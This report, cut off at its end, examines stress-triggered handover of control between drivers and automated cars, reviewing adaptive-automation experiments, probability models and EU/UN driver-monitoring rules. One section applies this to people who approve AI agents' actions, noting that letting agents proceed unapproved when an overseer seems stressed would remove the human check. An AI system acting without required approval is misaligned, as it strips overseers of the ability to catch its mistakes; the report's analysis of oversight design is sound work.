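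Mariajoseph, Gallina and colleagues, in *A Physiology-based Driver Readiness Estimation Model for Tuning ISO 26262 Controllability*, propose a system for Level 3 cars that would estimate stress and drowsiness from the driver's heart, skin and voice. If the driver were stressed or drowsy, the system would alert them and ask them to stop. In the worst case, it would stop the car itself and call an emergency contact.

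Mariajoseph and colleagues' results are weak evidence on which to stop a car. They tested their measurements on 12 volunteers aged 22 to 27, who named the colours of printed words and did sums under time pressure, but didn't drive. The heart measure was the ratio of slow to fast variation in heartbeat timing. They treated a rise above a person's resting value as possible stress and a fall as possible drowsiness. Although the test was designed to be stressful, the ratio was below the resting value in 62 of the 144 one-minute readings, including all 12 from one volunteer.

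A stressed person driving manually in easy conditions is a much better candidate for handing control back to the automation. For example, a driver on a dry, quiet motorway may have just had terrible news by phone. The automation can handle these conditions, and the stress has nothing to do with the driving. It makes sense for the car to offer to drive, particularly at Level 3, because at Level 2 the driver would still have to monitor the system.

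Automation may not work in many of the conditions that stress drivers. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) simulated a Level 3 system on a Swedish highway. The system worked only up to 80 km/h, in free-flowing traffic and with clear lane markings, and it prompted the driver to take over when the car approached merging traffic. A system with those limits would not help a driver worried about merging, congestion or faded markings.

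### When the driver is right to be alarmed

A driver supervising an automated car may have a racing heart because the car is drifting towards a barrier. The driver's alarm is then evidence that the machine is failing, so it would be wrong for the trigger to keep the machine in control.

Suppose a machine fault is present 0.1 per cent of the time. The driver's heart rate is high in 60 per cent of cases with a fault and 5 per cent of cases without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault when heart rate is high is

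(0.001 × 0.6) ÷ (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.2%

Suppose that a stressed human would fail 1 per cent of the time, that failures are equally harmful whoever is in control, and that switching has no drawbacks. The human is then slightly safer than the machine. A designer who used the machine's unadjusted fault rate of 0.1 per cent would conclude that the machine was ten times safer than the human.

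The answer depends on the assumptions:

| Faults overall | High heart rate when there is a fault | Faults when heart rate is high | Safer controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.2% | Human |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% | Machine |
| 0.01% | 60% | 0.12% | Machine |
| 1% | 60% | 10.8% | Human |

(In every row, heart rate is high in 5 per cent of cases without a fault, and the stressed human fails 1 per cent of the time.)

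The 60 per cent is probably too high for heart rate, which responds slowly and didn't change significantly even when passengers went through a simulated crash. Skin conductance would be stronger evidence of a sudden fright. The 1 per cent may be too low for the human, because taking over from a machine during a fault is harder than ordinary driving.

The value of a high heart rate as evidence of a fault in the car also depends on what the driver is watching. It is almost no evidence if they are watching a horror film, but much better evidence if they have been looking at the road and suddenly grab the wheel, in which case the car should let them steer. Manual driving raises a related problem, because fog or heavy rain can frighten the driver and obscure the cameras' view at the same time. A handback would then give control to a system impaired by the same weather that frightened the driver.

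Drivers may also be alarmed because they don't know whether they or the car is driving. This confusion may show up as stress in heart and skin signals, according to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025). If the car responded by switching control without explanation, it would add to the confusion that triggered the switch.

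### Taking control without consent

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability to analyse when a machine may take authority from a driver who hasn't agreed to give it up. In one of their cases, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver doesn't respond. The computer has to recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking. It can then either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. The chances of preventing an accident are

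warning = P(recognises danger) × P(notices inaction) × P(driver responds)

braking = P(recognises danger) × P(notices inaction)

Automatic braking is always at least as effective as a warning, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. In an example with invented probabilities, the two steps that both systems need succeed with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, and the driver responds correctly to a warning with a probability of 0.80. A warning would then prevent 75 per cent of accidents and automatic braking 94 per cent.

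The computer may also misclassify a safe situation as dangerous. Inagaki and Sheridan show that this is equally likely whether the system warns the driver or brakes automatically. They consider false warnings a crucial issue because drivers may come to distrust the system, but they rate needless braking as more serious because the car could be hit from behind. Suppose the computer checks the road a million times, and 1,000 of those checks are emergencies in which the driver has failed to brake. Automatic braking would prevent about 188 more accidents than warnings. If the computer also misclassified 1 per cent of the safe situations, it would brake needlessly about 9,900 times. Automatic braking would then be better only if the average extra harm of a needless stop, compared with a false warning, was less than about 2 per cent of the harm of an accident.

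A computer makes fewer mistakes if it waits to collect more information before acting. Automatic brakes can wait longer than a warning can, because they work almost immediately, while a driver needs time to respond. A heart-rate trigger doesn't have this advantage, because the pulse may not change until the emergency is over.

Inagaki and Sheridan's other case is a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster vehicle approaches from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that changing lanes takes more force (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong. With soft protection, the driver can still change lanes by steering harder.

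In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake and hard protection prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but may object when it stops them from doing what they want. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai report in *Support by Warning or by Action* that participants accepted automation that started by itself as long as it couldn't surprise them. Drivers would probably dislike a stress-triggered handback because it would take the wheel while they were using it, and would surprise them because they couldn't see the reason on the road.

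Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis supports automatic intervention when the computer has detected both a danger and that the human has either not acted or acted unsuitably. A fast pulse doesn't establish either condition. If a frightened driver were already braking hard for the car ahead, their system would not intervene, but one triggered by stress might interrupt the driver.

### Authority and responsibility

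Many designers hold that the human must always have final authority because the human is responsible for what happens. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority is of little use to someone with no time to exercise it. They argue that it may be unwise to blame a person for an accident that left almost no time to act, just because they were formally in charge. They also ask whether a machine should do nothing when it has detected that the driver is too late.

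Their reply is convincing for an emergency that lasts a second or two, but much less so for ordinary stress, which can last for minutes and leaves plenty of time to ask whether the driver wants help.

Responsibility is a harder problem when the automated mode is only Level 2. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) holds that responsibility should go with control. It notes that drivers remain legally accountable under partial automation, even though the automation can weaken their sense of responsibility for what the car does. After an automatic handback to Level 2, a driver would be accountable for supervising a system they hadn't switched on.

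One compromise, which Inagaki and Sheridan favour, is to let the machine take control but allow the driver to take it back at any time. A panicking driver could also take it back, and if half of the drivers who needed help did so, the handback would protect only half as many people. But when most alarms are false, most of the drivers who override the machine will be right to do so, and an easy override limits the harm from false alarms.

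### Confusion about who is driving

Switching control between driver and car creates a risk of mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about which mode the car is in. Kim and colleagues studied this with 16 drivers in a modified Volvo that offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. During Level 3, a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and control switched several times in each direction.

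Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, although the researchers had told them to keep holding it. Three drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off by pressing a pedal and didn't understand why it had stopped. After takeover requests, three were unsure which mode they were in. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, but it had returned to manual driving. A driver who made that mistake might fail to brake because they expected the car to do it.

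All three drivers were confused only after their first takeover request, so practice may help. Some of those who took their hands off in Level 2 may have been testing the system rather than mistaking it for Level 3. The experiment had no comparison group with fewer modes. However, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and others in which people made more mode errors when the car alternated between partial and conditional automation than when it offered only partial automation.

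Mode confusion doesn't usually end in disaster. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe three on-road studies of Teslas in which drivers repeatedly experienced mode confusion, but it never led to a hazard. In one, the researcher Mica Endsley recorded six months of her own driving, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem with the automation. In another, it was common even though the drivers were alert and motivated to stay in control.

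None of these studies tested a handback triggered by stress, which could be more confusing than a mode change the driver makes. Endsley's car changed modes because she moved a lever, even if it was sometimes the wrong one. A driver whose stress triggered a handback wouldn't have done anything to cause it and might miss a message about it. A clear display and sound would help, but Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers had both and still failed to notice that the automation had switched off.

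Transferring control gradually might make the change less abrupt. In *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019), a safety system takes over from the driver within 3 seconds at the lowest level of risk, 1 second at the middle level and half a second at the highest. It returns control gradually once the danger has passed. During the transfer, the car follows a weighted combination of the driver's and the system's commands.

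During a gradual transfer, combining the driver's and the system's steering can send the car in a direction that neither was steering. Suppose the driver steers 6 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and the system steers 6 degrees right. If each has half the control, the car continues straight toward the obstacle. Gradual transfer is therefore safest when the driver's and the system's actions are roughly the same.

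### Repeated switching and the stress of losing control

A driver's heart rate fluctuates, so a trigger with a single threshold could switch control back and forth. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1996), in *Pilot Performance And Preference For Short Cycles of Automation*, switched a simulated flying task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes such cycling as a problematic long-term strategy because of the drawbacks of handing over control. A heart-rate trigger would switch control at irregular intervals, which a driver would find harder to anticipate than the fixed intervals in the 1996 study.

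Two remedies can reduce the number of switches. One is to use separate thresholds for turning the automation on and off, which engineers call hysteresis. The other is a minimum holding time, during which the trigger can't reverse its last decision. Suppose a car reads the driver's heart rate every ten seconds and gets:

86, 91, 89, 92, 88, 93, 96, 91, 88, 91, 84, 82

The driver starts in control. With a single threshold of 90, the automation takes over at the second reading and gives control back at the third. In all, control changes eight times in less than two minutes.

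| Rule | Changes of control |
|---|---|
| On above 90, off below 90 | 8 |
| On above 95, off below 85 | 2 |
| On above 90, off below 90, held for at least 60 seconds | 2 |
| On above 95, off below 85, held for at least 60 seconds | 1 |

Both remedies have drawbacks. The higher "on" threshold delays the response by 50 seconds in this example, and the lower "off" threshold and the holding time can keep the machine in control after the driver has recovered. The holding time should restrict only the trigger, so the driver can still take over immediately. The automation may also reach conditions it can't handle during the hold, so the car needs a safe way to end the drive if that happens.

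These remedies don't address the stress caused by losing control. If an unwanted handback makes a driver angry or frightened, their heart rate may stay above the "off" threshold, and the car will keep control because of the stress it is causing. There is little direct evidence about how likely this is. In the experiments described earlier, drivers' heart rates were often lower in automated than in manual driving, but the participants knew the car would be driving. Someone who unexpectedly loses control of the steering may react very differently.

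It is safest to return control to the driver regardless of their heart rate. The driver could ask for control, and the car could check that they are looking at the road and holding the wheel. A stressed driver who wants to drive and is paying attention should not have to calm down first.

### Choosing a response that fits the evidence

This table ranks the possible responses from least to most harmful if the driver is actually fine.

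| Response | Likely harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Hold back phone calls and unimportant messages | The driver misses a call |
| Issue a planned takeover request earlier | The driver has to stop reading or working sooner than necessary |
| Suggest automated driving | A message distracts the driver, perhaps at a busy moment |
| Stiffen the steering wheel against a particular manoeuvre | The driver has to use more force to do something safe |
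| Start automated driving without asking, but let the driver override it | The driver may not know who is in control |
| Stop the car | Other vehicles may hit it |
| Seize control and block the driver from taking it back | Nobody in the car can correct the machine's mistakes |

The order of the last two is debatable, because an unnecessary stop in a fast lane is immediately dangerous, while blocking a competent driver does serious harm only if the machine also makes a mistake.

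If 6.9 per cent of alarms are true, there are about 13 false alarms for each true one. A response is therefore worthwhile only if its benefit when the alarm is true is at least 13 times its harm when the alarm is false. Holding back phone calls could easily meet that standard, because it does almost no harm and makes the driver's task a little easier, but starting automated driving without asking the driver probably couldn't.

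Better evidence would justify a stronger response. In the earlier example that combined a stress alarm with dangerous weaving, 82 per cent of alarms were true. It might then be reasonable to hand control back to the automation, provided it could handle the road and the driver could override it. Stopping the car requires evidence that nobody is able to drive, such as a series of ignored warnings. The law requires some automated cars to stop in that situation.

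The car could respond in stages, holding back phone calls when the driver's heart rate first rises, then offering to drive if their heart rate stays high. If the driver declines and keeps driving well, the car should leave them in control, because their answer and their steering are better evidence of whether they can drive safely than their pulse is.

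## Has it worked for people supervising other automated systems?

It has worked only partly, and the best results came from signals other than heart rate. Since the 1990s, researchers have built systems that measure an operator's bodily signals and change the automation while the person works, an approach called adaptive automation. Some of these systems improved performance, but most relied on brain activity. The system closest to a heart-rate trigger gave its operators far more help than the comparison system did, so its results can't show whether the timing of that help mattered.

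### NASA's feedback test

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes a system that NASA built to judge whether automated flight decks suit the people who use them. Scalp electrodes recorded people's brain waves while they worked. Software turned the recording into an index of engagement (how absorbed the person was) and used it to decide which tasks to automate.

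The best index they found was

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

where each term is the strength of brain waves in one band of frequencies. Beta waves are fast and tend to accompany alertness, while the slower alpha and theta waves tend to be stronger in people who are relaxed or drowsy. If beta is 12 and alpha and theta are 20 each, the index is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. If alpha then drops to 10, the index rises to 0.4.

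Pope and colleagues needed to choose between four candidate indices without knowing how engaged anyone really was, so they ran the system in two opposite ways. Under negative feedback, the system automated a task when the index was high and gave the task back when the index was low. A person who gets a task back becomes more engaged. If the index follows engagement, it should then rise until the system automates the task again, and then fall, so control should switch back and forth in short, steady cycles.

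Under positive feedback, the system automated a task when the person was already disengaged, which should make them even less engaged. Control should therefore stay in one mode for longer and less regular periods. An index unrelated to the task would behave much the same under both kinds of feedback, so a bigger difference between the two indicates a better index.

The test is clever, but it shows only that the index responds to the task. An operator could switch regularly between manual and automatic control and still perform badly in both.

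The 1995 system also had a flaw, which Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) describe in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*. The system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, so it could take a task away from someone whose engagement had risen slightly but was still far below normal. Later versions compared the index with each person's own average.

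### Was it the timing or the help?

People often do better with help than without it, whatever triggers the help. To find out whether a bodily signal adds anything, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same amount of help at times unrelated to their own state. The usual method is called yoking. Each person in the comparison group gets an exact replay of the switches between manual and automatic control that the signal triggered for someone else.

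In a study by Prinzel and colleagues, 36 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high-pitched tones. For 12 students, their own brain activity switched the joystick task between manual and automatic. Another 12 got the same switches as the first group, regardless of their own brain activity, and the last 12 got a similar number in random order. The random group mattered because frequent switching can improve performance by itself. In one of the experiments by Scallen and colleagues, pilots tracked a target better when control changed every 15 seconds than when it changed less often.

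The brain-driven group averaged a tracking error of 8.55, compared with 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. They also rated their workload at 64 out of 100, while both other groups rated theirs at about 88. The yoked group had the same switches, so extra help can't explain the difference between it and the brain-driven group.

This is good evidence that timing can matter, but it has limits. The difference in tracking error between the groups was only just significant (the reported F of 3.31 corresponds to p = .049). Under negative feedback, control changed about 69 times in 16 minutes, or every 14 seconds, which would be intolerable in a car. The yoked group may also have done worse because the switches came at bad moments for them, which would make it an easier group to beat than one with no switching at all. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski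 and colleagues, 2013) includes a warning from Glenn Wilson, a specialist in these systems, that badly timed help can interfere with operators and add to their workload.

The result also didn't hold up well in a later experiment. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, used the same index with 36 students, half yoked to the other half. Besides tracking, these students also managed fuel levels and watched an automated system for failures. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of these tasks or in how they rated their workload, though the brain-driven group's tracking was slightly worse, with an average error of 29.8 compared with 28.1.

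Bailey and colleagues found one encouraging effect, on how well people remembered instrument readings when the screen went blank. In the yoked group, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they trusted automation too readily remembered less than the others. In the brain-driven group, they remembered about as much as the others. This could mean that the system kept complacent people more alert, but it was one significant result among many nonsignificant ones.

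The two experiments may have had different results because tracking was only one of several tasks in the second, so its timing mattered less. The first result could also have been partly due to chance, since each group had only 12 people.

### Letting people ask for help

A simpler system would give operators a button to press when they want help. Bailey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with another 36 students. Half could press the space bar to automate the tracking task for ten seconds, and the other half were yoked to them.

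The students with the button did worse than the yoked group. Their fuel-management error averaged 183 rather than 128, and they rated their workload at 73 out of 100 rather than 61. Both groups had identical automation, so the most likely explanation is that deciding when to ask for help was an extra task. Students who pressed the button more often also had larger tracking errors, although they may have pressed it because they were already struggling.

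Bailey and colleagues then compared the students with the button to the brain-driven group from the first experiment. Performance didn't differ significantly, but the brain-driven group rated their workload 20 per cent lower. This comparison is weaker than the other two because the groups probably had very different amounts of help. Most students with the button used automation only about 7 per cent of the time, whereas Prinzel and colleagues' brain-driven system divided the time roughly equally between automatic and manual tracking. If the system did the same here, the brain-driven group did much less tracking by hand, which could explain why their work felt easier.

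These results are slight evidence against having a car offer to drive when its driver seems stressed, because deciding whether to accept takes attention. However, pressing the space bar gave a student only ten seconds of relief, while a driver who accepts the car's offer might not have to think about it again for half an hour.

### Drone operators

The strongest case for timing help by bodily signals comes from *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (Wilson and Russell, 2007). Volunteers operated simulated drones while a neural network used these signals to detect high and low mental workload. When it detected high workload, the system made the task easier.

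Operators did better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. The benefit was greater when the researchers set the task's difficulty for each operator than when they used a group average. These results support both the timing of the help and personal calibration. But the network detected workload, which is easier to create in a laboratory than severe stress, and a trained network's success doesn't show that pulse alone would be enough. In the 2013 review, Wilson recommends combining several signals, such as those from the brain, heart and eyes.

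Wrong detections are still a problem. For software used to plan drone routes, Afergan (2014) suggests two ways to limit the harm they cause. The system should act only when it is highly confident about the operator's state, and it should change only the parts of the display the operator has no reason to be watching. The second precaution avoids confusing the operator, but it can't be used when transferring control of a car, because the driver needs to know whether the car is steering itself.

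### The Sheffield cabin-air system

Ting, Nassef and colleagues came closest to testing a heart-rate trigger in *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state* (2010). Their volunteers at the University of Sheffield ran a simulated air supply for a space capsule. They had to keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within safe ranges, and the software could control any of the five automatically. The volunteers also acknowledged alarms and recorded an oxygen tank's level every minute.

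The researchers first looked for signals that changed with workload. Eleven volunteers, all with more than ten hours of training, ran the plant while the number of quantities they controlled by hand rose from one to five and then fell again. They coped well until they controlled all five, when the share of time in the safe range fell to 90 per cent.

Heart rate didn't track workload in this experiment. It fell from each stage to the next, whether the work was getting harder or easier, probably because people were settling down. It would also fail NASA's feedback test, because giving the operator more work wouldn't raise it again. The researchers also measured slow heart rate variability (HRV), at about one cycle every ten seconds, which previous research had linked to mental effort. HRV did better and seemed to follow workload in individuals, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.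 The only bodily measure that significantly followed workload was a ratio of two kinds of brain wave, which the researchers called the task load index (p = .047).

They used HRV and the task load index to predict how well each operator would control the plant. The model used fuzzy logic, which allows a reading to belong partly to one category and partly to another. Under its rules, an operator with low HRV and a high task load index would probably let the plant drift out of range.

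Suppose that an HRV reading counts as 30 per cent "small" and 70 per cent "medium", and that the task load index is clearly "big". The rule for small HRV predicts poor control, say 80 per cent of the time in range, and the rule for medium HRV predicts fair control, say 90 per cent. Combining them in proportion gives

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87 per cent

(The numbers are invented, and the real calculation was more complicated.) Everyone had the same rules, but a computer adjusted each rule's weight to fit the individual.

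A second set of rules combined this prediction with how far the plant had already drifted towards the edge of its safe ranges. These rules estimated the risk of an error:

| Predicted control by the operator | Little drift | Some drift | A lot of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Fair | Low risk | Low risk | High risk |
| Good | Low risk | Low risk | High risk |

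The operator's bodily signals affect the result only in the middle column. When the plant is stable, the risk is low however strained the operator seems, and when it has drifted a lot, the risk is high however relaxed they seem. This design is sensible because the plant's state is more direct evidence than the operator's body, but it means that heart rate had little influence on the decision.

When the model predicted an error, the system put one more quantity under automatic control. It did the same immediately if the plant left its safe range, and then waited 150 seconds before making another change, to avoid rapid switching. When there was no error and no predicted error, it gave one quantity back to the operator.

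The system averaged the bodily signals over 128 seconds, enough for about 13 of the slow cycles in heart rate. In *Using cardiovascular measures for adaptive automation*, Stuiver (2015) describes a faster system whose 30-second window contains only three. Stuiver notes that researchers normally check heart recordings by eye for errors such as missed beats, which isn't possible in real time, and therefore suggests that the software track how reliable the data are and give poor data less weight.

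### What the Sheffield results show

Nine of the volunteers then used the complete system in three 40-minute runs. Both predicted and actual errors could increase the automation in the first and third runs, but only actual errors could in the second. Some weeks later, the researchers held another session in which the predictions no longer used data on how far the plant had drifted.

| Session | What could increase automation | Average level of automation | Average error | Changes caused by predictions, per run |
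|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Predicted and actual errors | 1.83 | 0.048 | 3.3 |
| First | Actual errors only | 0.51 | 0.073 | 0 |
| First | Predicted and actual errors (repeat) | 1.29 | 0.064 | 3.8 |
| Second | Predicted and actual errors | 1.22 | 0.042 | 1.1 |
| Second | Actual errors only | 0.49 | 0.076 | 0 |
| Second | Predicted and actual errors (repeat) | 1.23 | 0.056 | 2.2 |

In the first session, average error was about a third lower in the first run than in the second. But the level of automation was also about three and a half times as high in the first run, and it was higher for all nine volunteers. Someone with fewer quantities to control should make fewer errors, even if the help comes at random times. The experiment had no yoked group, which would have received the same amount of automation regardless of its own arousal, so it couldn't separate the effect of the timing from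 the effect of the amount.

Ting and colleagues' table of individual results doesn't support their claim that all the operators benefited. Three of the nine had more error in the first run than in the second. When the researchers repeated the first condition, five of the nine did worse than they had with the simpler system. A paired t-test on these figures gives p ≈ .24 for the first comparison and p ≈ .47 for the repeat, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

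The second session is a better test of bodily signals because the predictions no longer relied on the plant's drift. Average error was again lower with predictions, but the level of automation was still about two and a half times as high. The predictions also caused fewer changes than before. Judging by the averages, only seven people completed the first run and six completed each of the others.

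Ting and colleagues say that people's bodies respond too differently for adjusted weights to solve the problem. They also warn that a low task load index could mean that the work is easy, that the operator isn't trying, or that the operator is exhausted. An easy job might call for less automation and an exhausted operator for more, so a system that can't distinguish them could do the opposite of what is needed.

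### Pilots and heart signals

Stephen Fairclough and two colleagues at Liverpool John Moores University ran a better experiment on heart signals, with yoked controls and no measures of brain activity. *Real-Time Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Automation Systems*, a collection of symposium abstracts by Boucsein, Miyake and Fairclough (2005), describes it. Thirty people did flight-like tasks for 65 minutes. One group's heart, breathing, skin and eye signals controlled the automation, a second group was yoked to the first, and a third had no automation. The researchers set the thresholds separately for each person. The abstract doesn't report whether any group performed better.

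Troyer, Hagl and Jakobi (2025), in *Mayday, Mayday!*, studied the more basic question of whether heart signals follow pilots' workload at all. At the German Aerospace Center, eight professional airline-qualified pilots flew a simulator in pairs and dealt with an engine failure or a fuel leak. On some flights, an AI assistant assessed the situation and suggested options, such as other airports where they could land. The pilots wore chest straps and rated their workload aloud twice on each flight, after dealing with the immediate emergency and after deciding what to do next.

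The correlations between RMSSD and the workload pilots reported were slightly positive (0.13 and 0.29), and neither was significant. They should have been negative if RMSSD measured workload. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate link in the expected direction, and the pilots generally found the work easy.

RMSSD did change over the course of a flight, but in a way that would be awkward for a trigger:

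| Phase | Average RMSSD of the pilot flying |
|---|---|
| Before the emergency | 32.3 ms |
| Emergency | 31.1 ms |
| Deciding what to do | 28.3 ms |
| Break | 29.0 ms |

On average, a trigger set just above 29 milliseconds would not have activated during the emergency, but would then have activated while the pilots were making their decision and while they were resting. The pilots also talked a lot while deciding, and talking can lower HRV by itself. Troyer and colleagues suggest that the pilots may not have felt threatened by a simulated emergency.

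The pilots' RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, was almost the same with the AI assistant (28.2 milliseconds) as without it (28.3). All the pilots flew without the assistant first, so practice could have hidden any extra effort of using an unfamiliar system. Troyer and colleagues only measured the pilots' heart activity and did not use it to change anything in the simulator.

HRV can also change for more than one reason during a long session. In another experiment in the 2005 collection, 16 students flew four simulated missions with different amounts of turbulence. HRV fell as the turbulence got stronger, but it also fell from one mission to the next. Skin responses distinguished the two effects better because they became more frequent with turbulence and less frequent as the missions went on. A system that used only HRV might therefore have confused long flying time with rough air.

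### When the operator has too little to do

In *Psychophysiology and Adaptive Automation*, Byrne and Parasuraman (1996) made an influential case for using bodily signals in two ways. Researchers can use them to study how different kinds of automation affect people, and the automated system can use them, alongside measures of performance, to decide when to change the automation. Byrne and Parasuraman thought the signals might be especially useful for preventing the decline in performance that occurs when automation leaves the operator with too little to do (underload).

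Their reasoning fits self-driving cars, where there is no steering to judge the driver by. Wilson describes the same problem in the 2013 review for highly automated cockpits, where a pilot who has stopped paying attention to the autopilot may look exactly like one who is watching it carefully.

A trigger with only an upper heart-rate limit would miss underload, though. *A psychophysiological approach to the assessment of work underload* (1993) reports that heart rate falls as underload increases. The 2005 collection includes recordings from 13 Austrian Airlines pilots on flights between Vienna and Delhi or Tokyo. After four and a half hours, their heart rates averaged 57 to 60 beats per minute, and seven had at least one five-minute period averaging below 50.

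A lower limit on heart rate would catch these periods, but also many pilots who were simply fit and sitting still. The low heart rates in the recordings don't show that the pilots were flying badly.

Underload also needs a different remedy, because giving the automation more to do would make a bored operator even less involved. NASA's system instead gave tasks back to the operator when engagement fell. That is reasonable in a simulator, where the task is keeping a circle on a cross, but it would be reckless to hand control of a moving car to a driver who seemed to be falling asleep. It would be safer to wake the driver first, or to give an operator a small, safe task to keep them involved.

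### People who oversee AI software

None of these experiments involved remote drivers or people overseeing AI agents on a screen. Troyer and colleagues came closest, but their pilots used an AI assistant for a few minutes to solve a problem that an alarm had already alerted them to. People overseeing AI agents may have to notice a problem without an alarm.

The biggest difference between driving and supervising AI agents is what handing over control would mean. A car may be able to do the driver's job, but someone who approves or rejects changes proposed by AI agents to a company's customer records is there to catch the agents' mistakes. If the system responded to this person's fast pulse by letting the agents make changes without approval, it would remove the stressed person's check when it might be needed most.

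A better response would be to pause the agents or send their requests to another person. Pausing software is often less dangerous than stopping a car on a motorway, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the records unusable.

Long quiet periods are another difference. In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004) tested adaptive automation in a deliberately monotonous task. People watched for a green letter K for 40 minutes, but it still appeared once a minute. Someone overseeing reliable AI agents might see only two serious mistakes in an eight-hour day. Over that long, boredom is at least as likely as stress, and an experiment of less than an hour can't show how well any bodily signal would detect that boredom.

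The mistakes may also be invisible. A driver can see and feel a car drifting out of its lane, but an agent that changes the wrong customer's address produces a line of text that looks like all the others. The overseer's pulse has no reason to rise if they haven't noticed anything. Suppose that an overseer notices 40 per cent of serious mistakes, and that their heart rate clearly rises for 60 per cent of those. The signal would then accompany only 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent of serious mistakes. Every one of these would be a mistake that the overseer already knew about and could have reported by pressing a button. (In a car, there may be no time to press one, so alarm in a driver's body could be more useful as evidence that the automation is failing.)

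Overseeing software also depends more on judgement than on motor skill. In most of the experiments on adaptive automation, people kept a circle on a cross or a quantity within a range, and a computer could score them every second. Deciding whether an agent's plan is sound can take several minutes of reading, and a wrong decision may go unnoticed for weeks. Stress might make an overseer approve things too quickly or make them more careful, and we can't tell which from experiments on tracking.

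Giving automation more responsibility can also make people worse at dealing with its failures. Christopher Wickens explains in the 2013 review that people rely on automation too much and are worse at remembering choices they didn't make themselves. Wickens adds that this trade-off isn't inevitable, and that clear displays and training people to expect the unexpected may reduce it. An overseer who lets the agents do more during a stressful hour might therefore understand less afterward of what the agents did.

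In some ways, though, an overseer would be easier to measure than a driver. Overseers sit still, indoors, in fairly steady light, and often have minutes instead of seconds to respond. The 128-second window in the Sheffield system would be far too long for an emergency takeover but might be fine for deciding whether someone needs a break.

An office computer can also collect more direct evidence of inattention than heart rate. If someone approves 50 long requests in a row after looking at each for two seconds, that pattern suggests they have stopped reading. The software could insert harmless fake mistakes and count how many the person catches.

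Those fake mistakes would make a proper experiment possible. One group of overseers could take breaks when their heart signals suggested strain or boredom. Each person in a second group would be paired with someone in the first and take breaks at the same times and of the same length, whatever their own heart signals showed. If the first group caught more of the mistakes, timing breaks by heart signals would have helped more than extra rest alone.

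## What do cars use now, and what does the law allow?

Cars on sale in 2026 monitor drivers mainly by tracking their eyes, head position and steering. EU and UN rules let carmakers add heart signals but don't require them, and the UN rule on automated lane keeping would not let a fast pulse switch the system on. The limits are stricter at work, because EU law bans most software that infers employees' emotions from biometric data, and stress probably counts as an emotion.

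### Steering and gaze

New cars in the EU must have one system that warns drowsy drivers and another that warns distracted ones. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires carmakers to detect drowsiness mainly from how the person drives. Drowsy drivers make fewer tiny steering corrections than alert drivers, make more large, sudden ones, and wander more within the lane. Carmakers may add "physiological metrics" as a secondary source, which would include heart rate.

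The pass mark for drowsiness warning systems is low, which the European Commission explains by saying the technology is still relatively immature. A carmaker tests the system on at least ten people, who usually rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The system has to warn them by level 8. It passes if it detects more than 40 per cent of drowsy episodes on average, or 35 per cent in tests on an open road. Carmakers must keep errors low, but the pass mark includes no limit on false alarms, so a system that warned everybody every few minutes would meet it. Self-ratings are also a weak measure of sleepiness, because tired drivers misjudge their own vigilance.

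Distraction warnings use gaze. In the EU, they became compulsory for new types of vehicle on 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), and for all new vehicles two years later, according to *Monitoring eyes* (2023), a post on an investors' website. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who looks down at their lap, a phone or the centre console for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Warnings for cognitive distraction, when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else, are optional. In March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on the EU's distraction rules by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*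 (2026).

Many cars with partial automation also check for hands on the wheel by measuring either touch or small turning forces. Under UN Regulation No. 171, partial automation assists the driver but never replaces them, so the driver stays responsible.

### From a warning to an automatic stop

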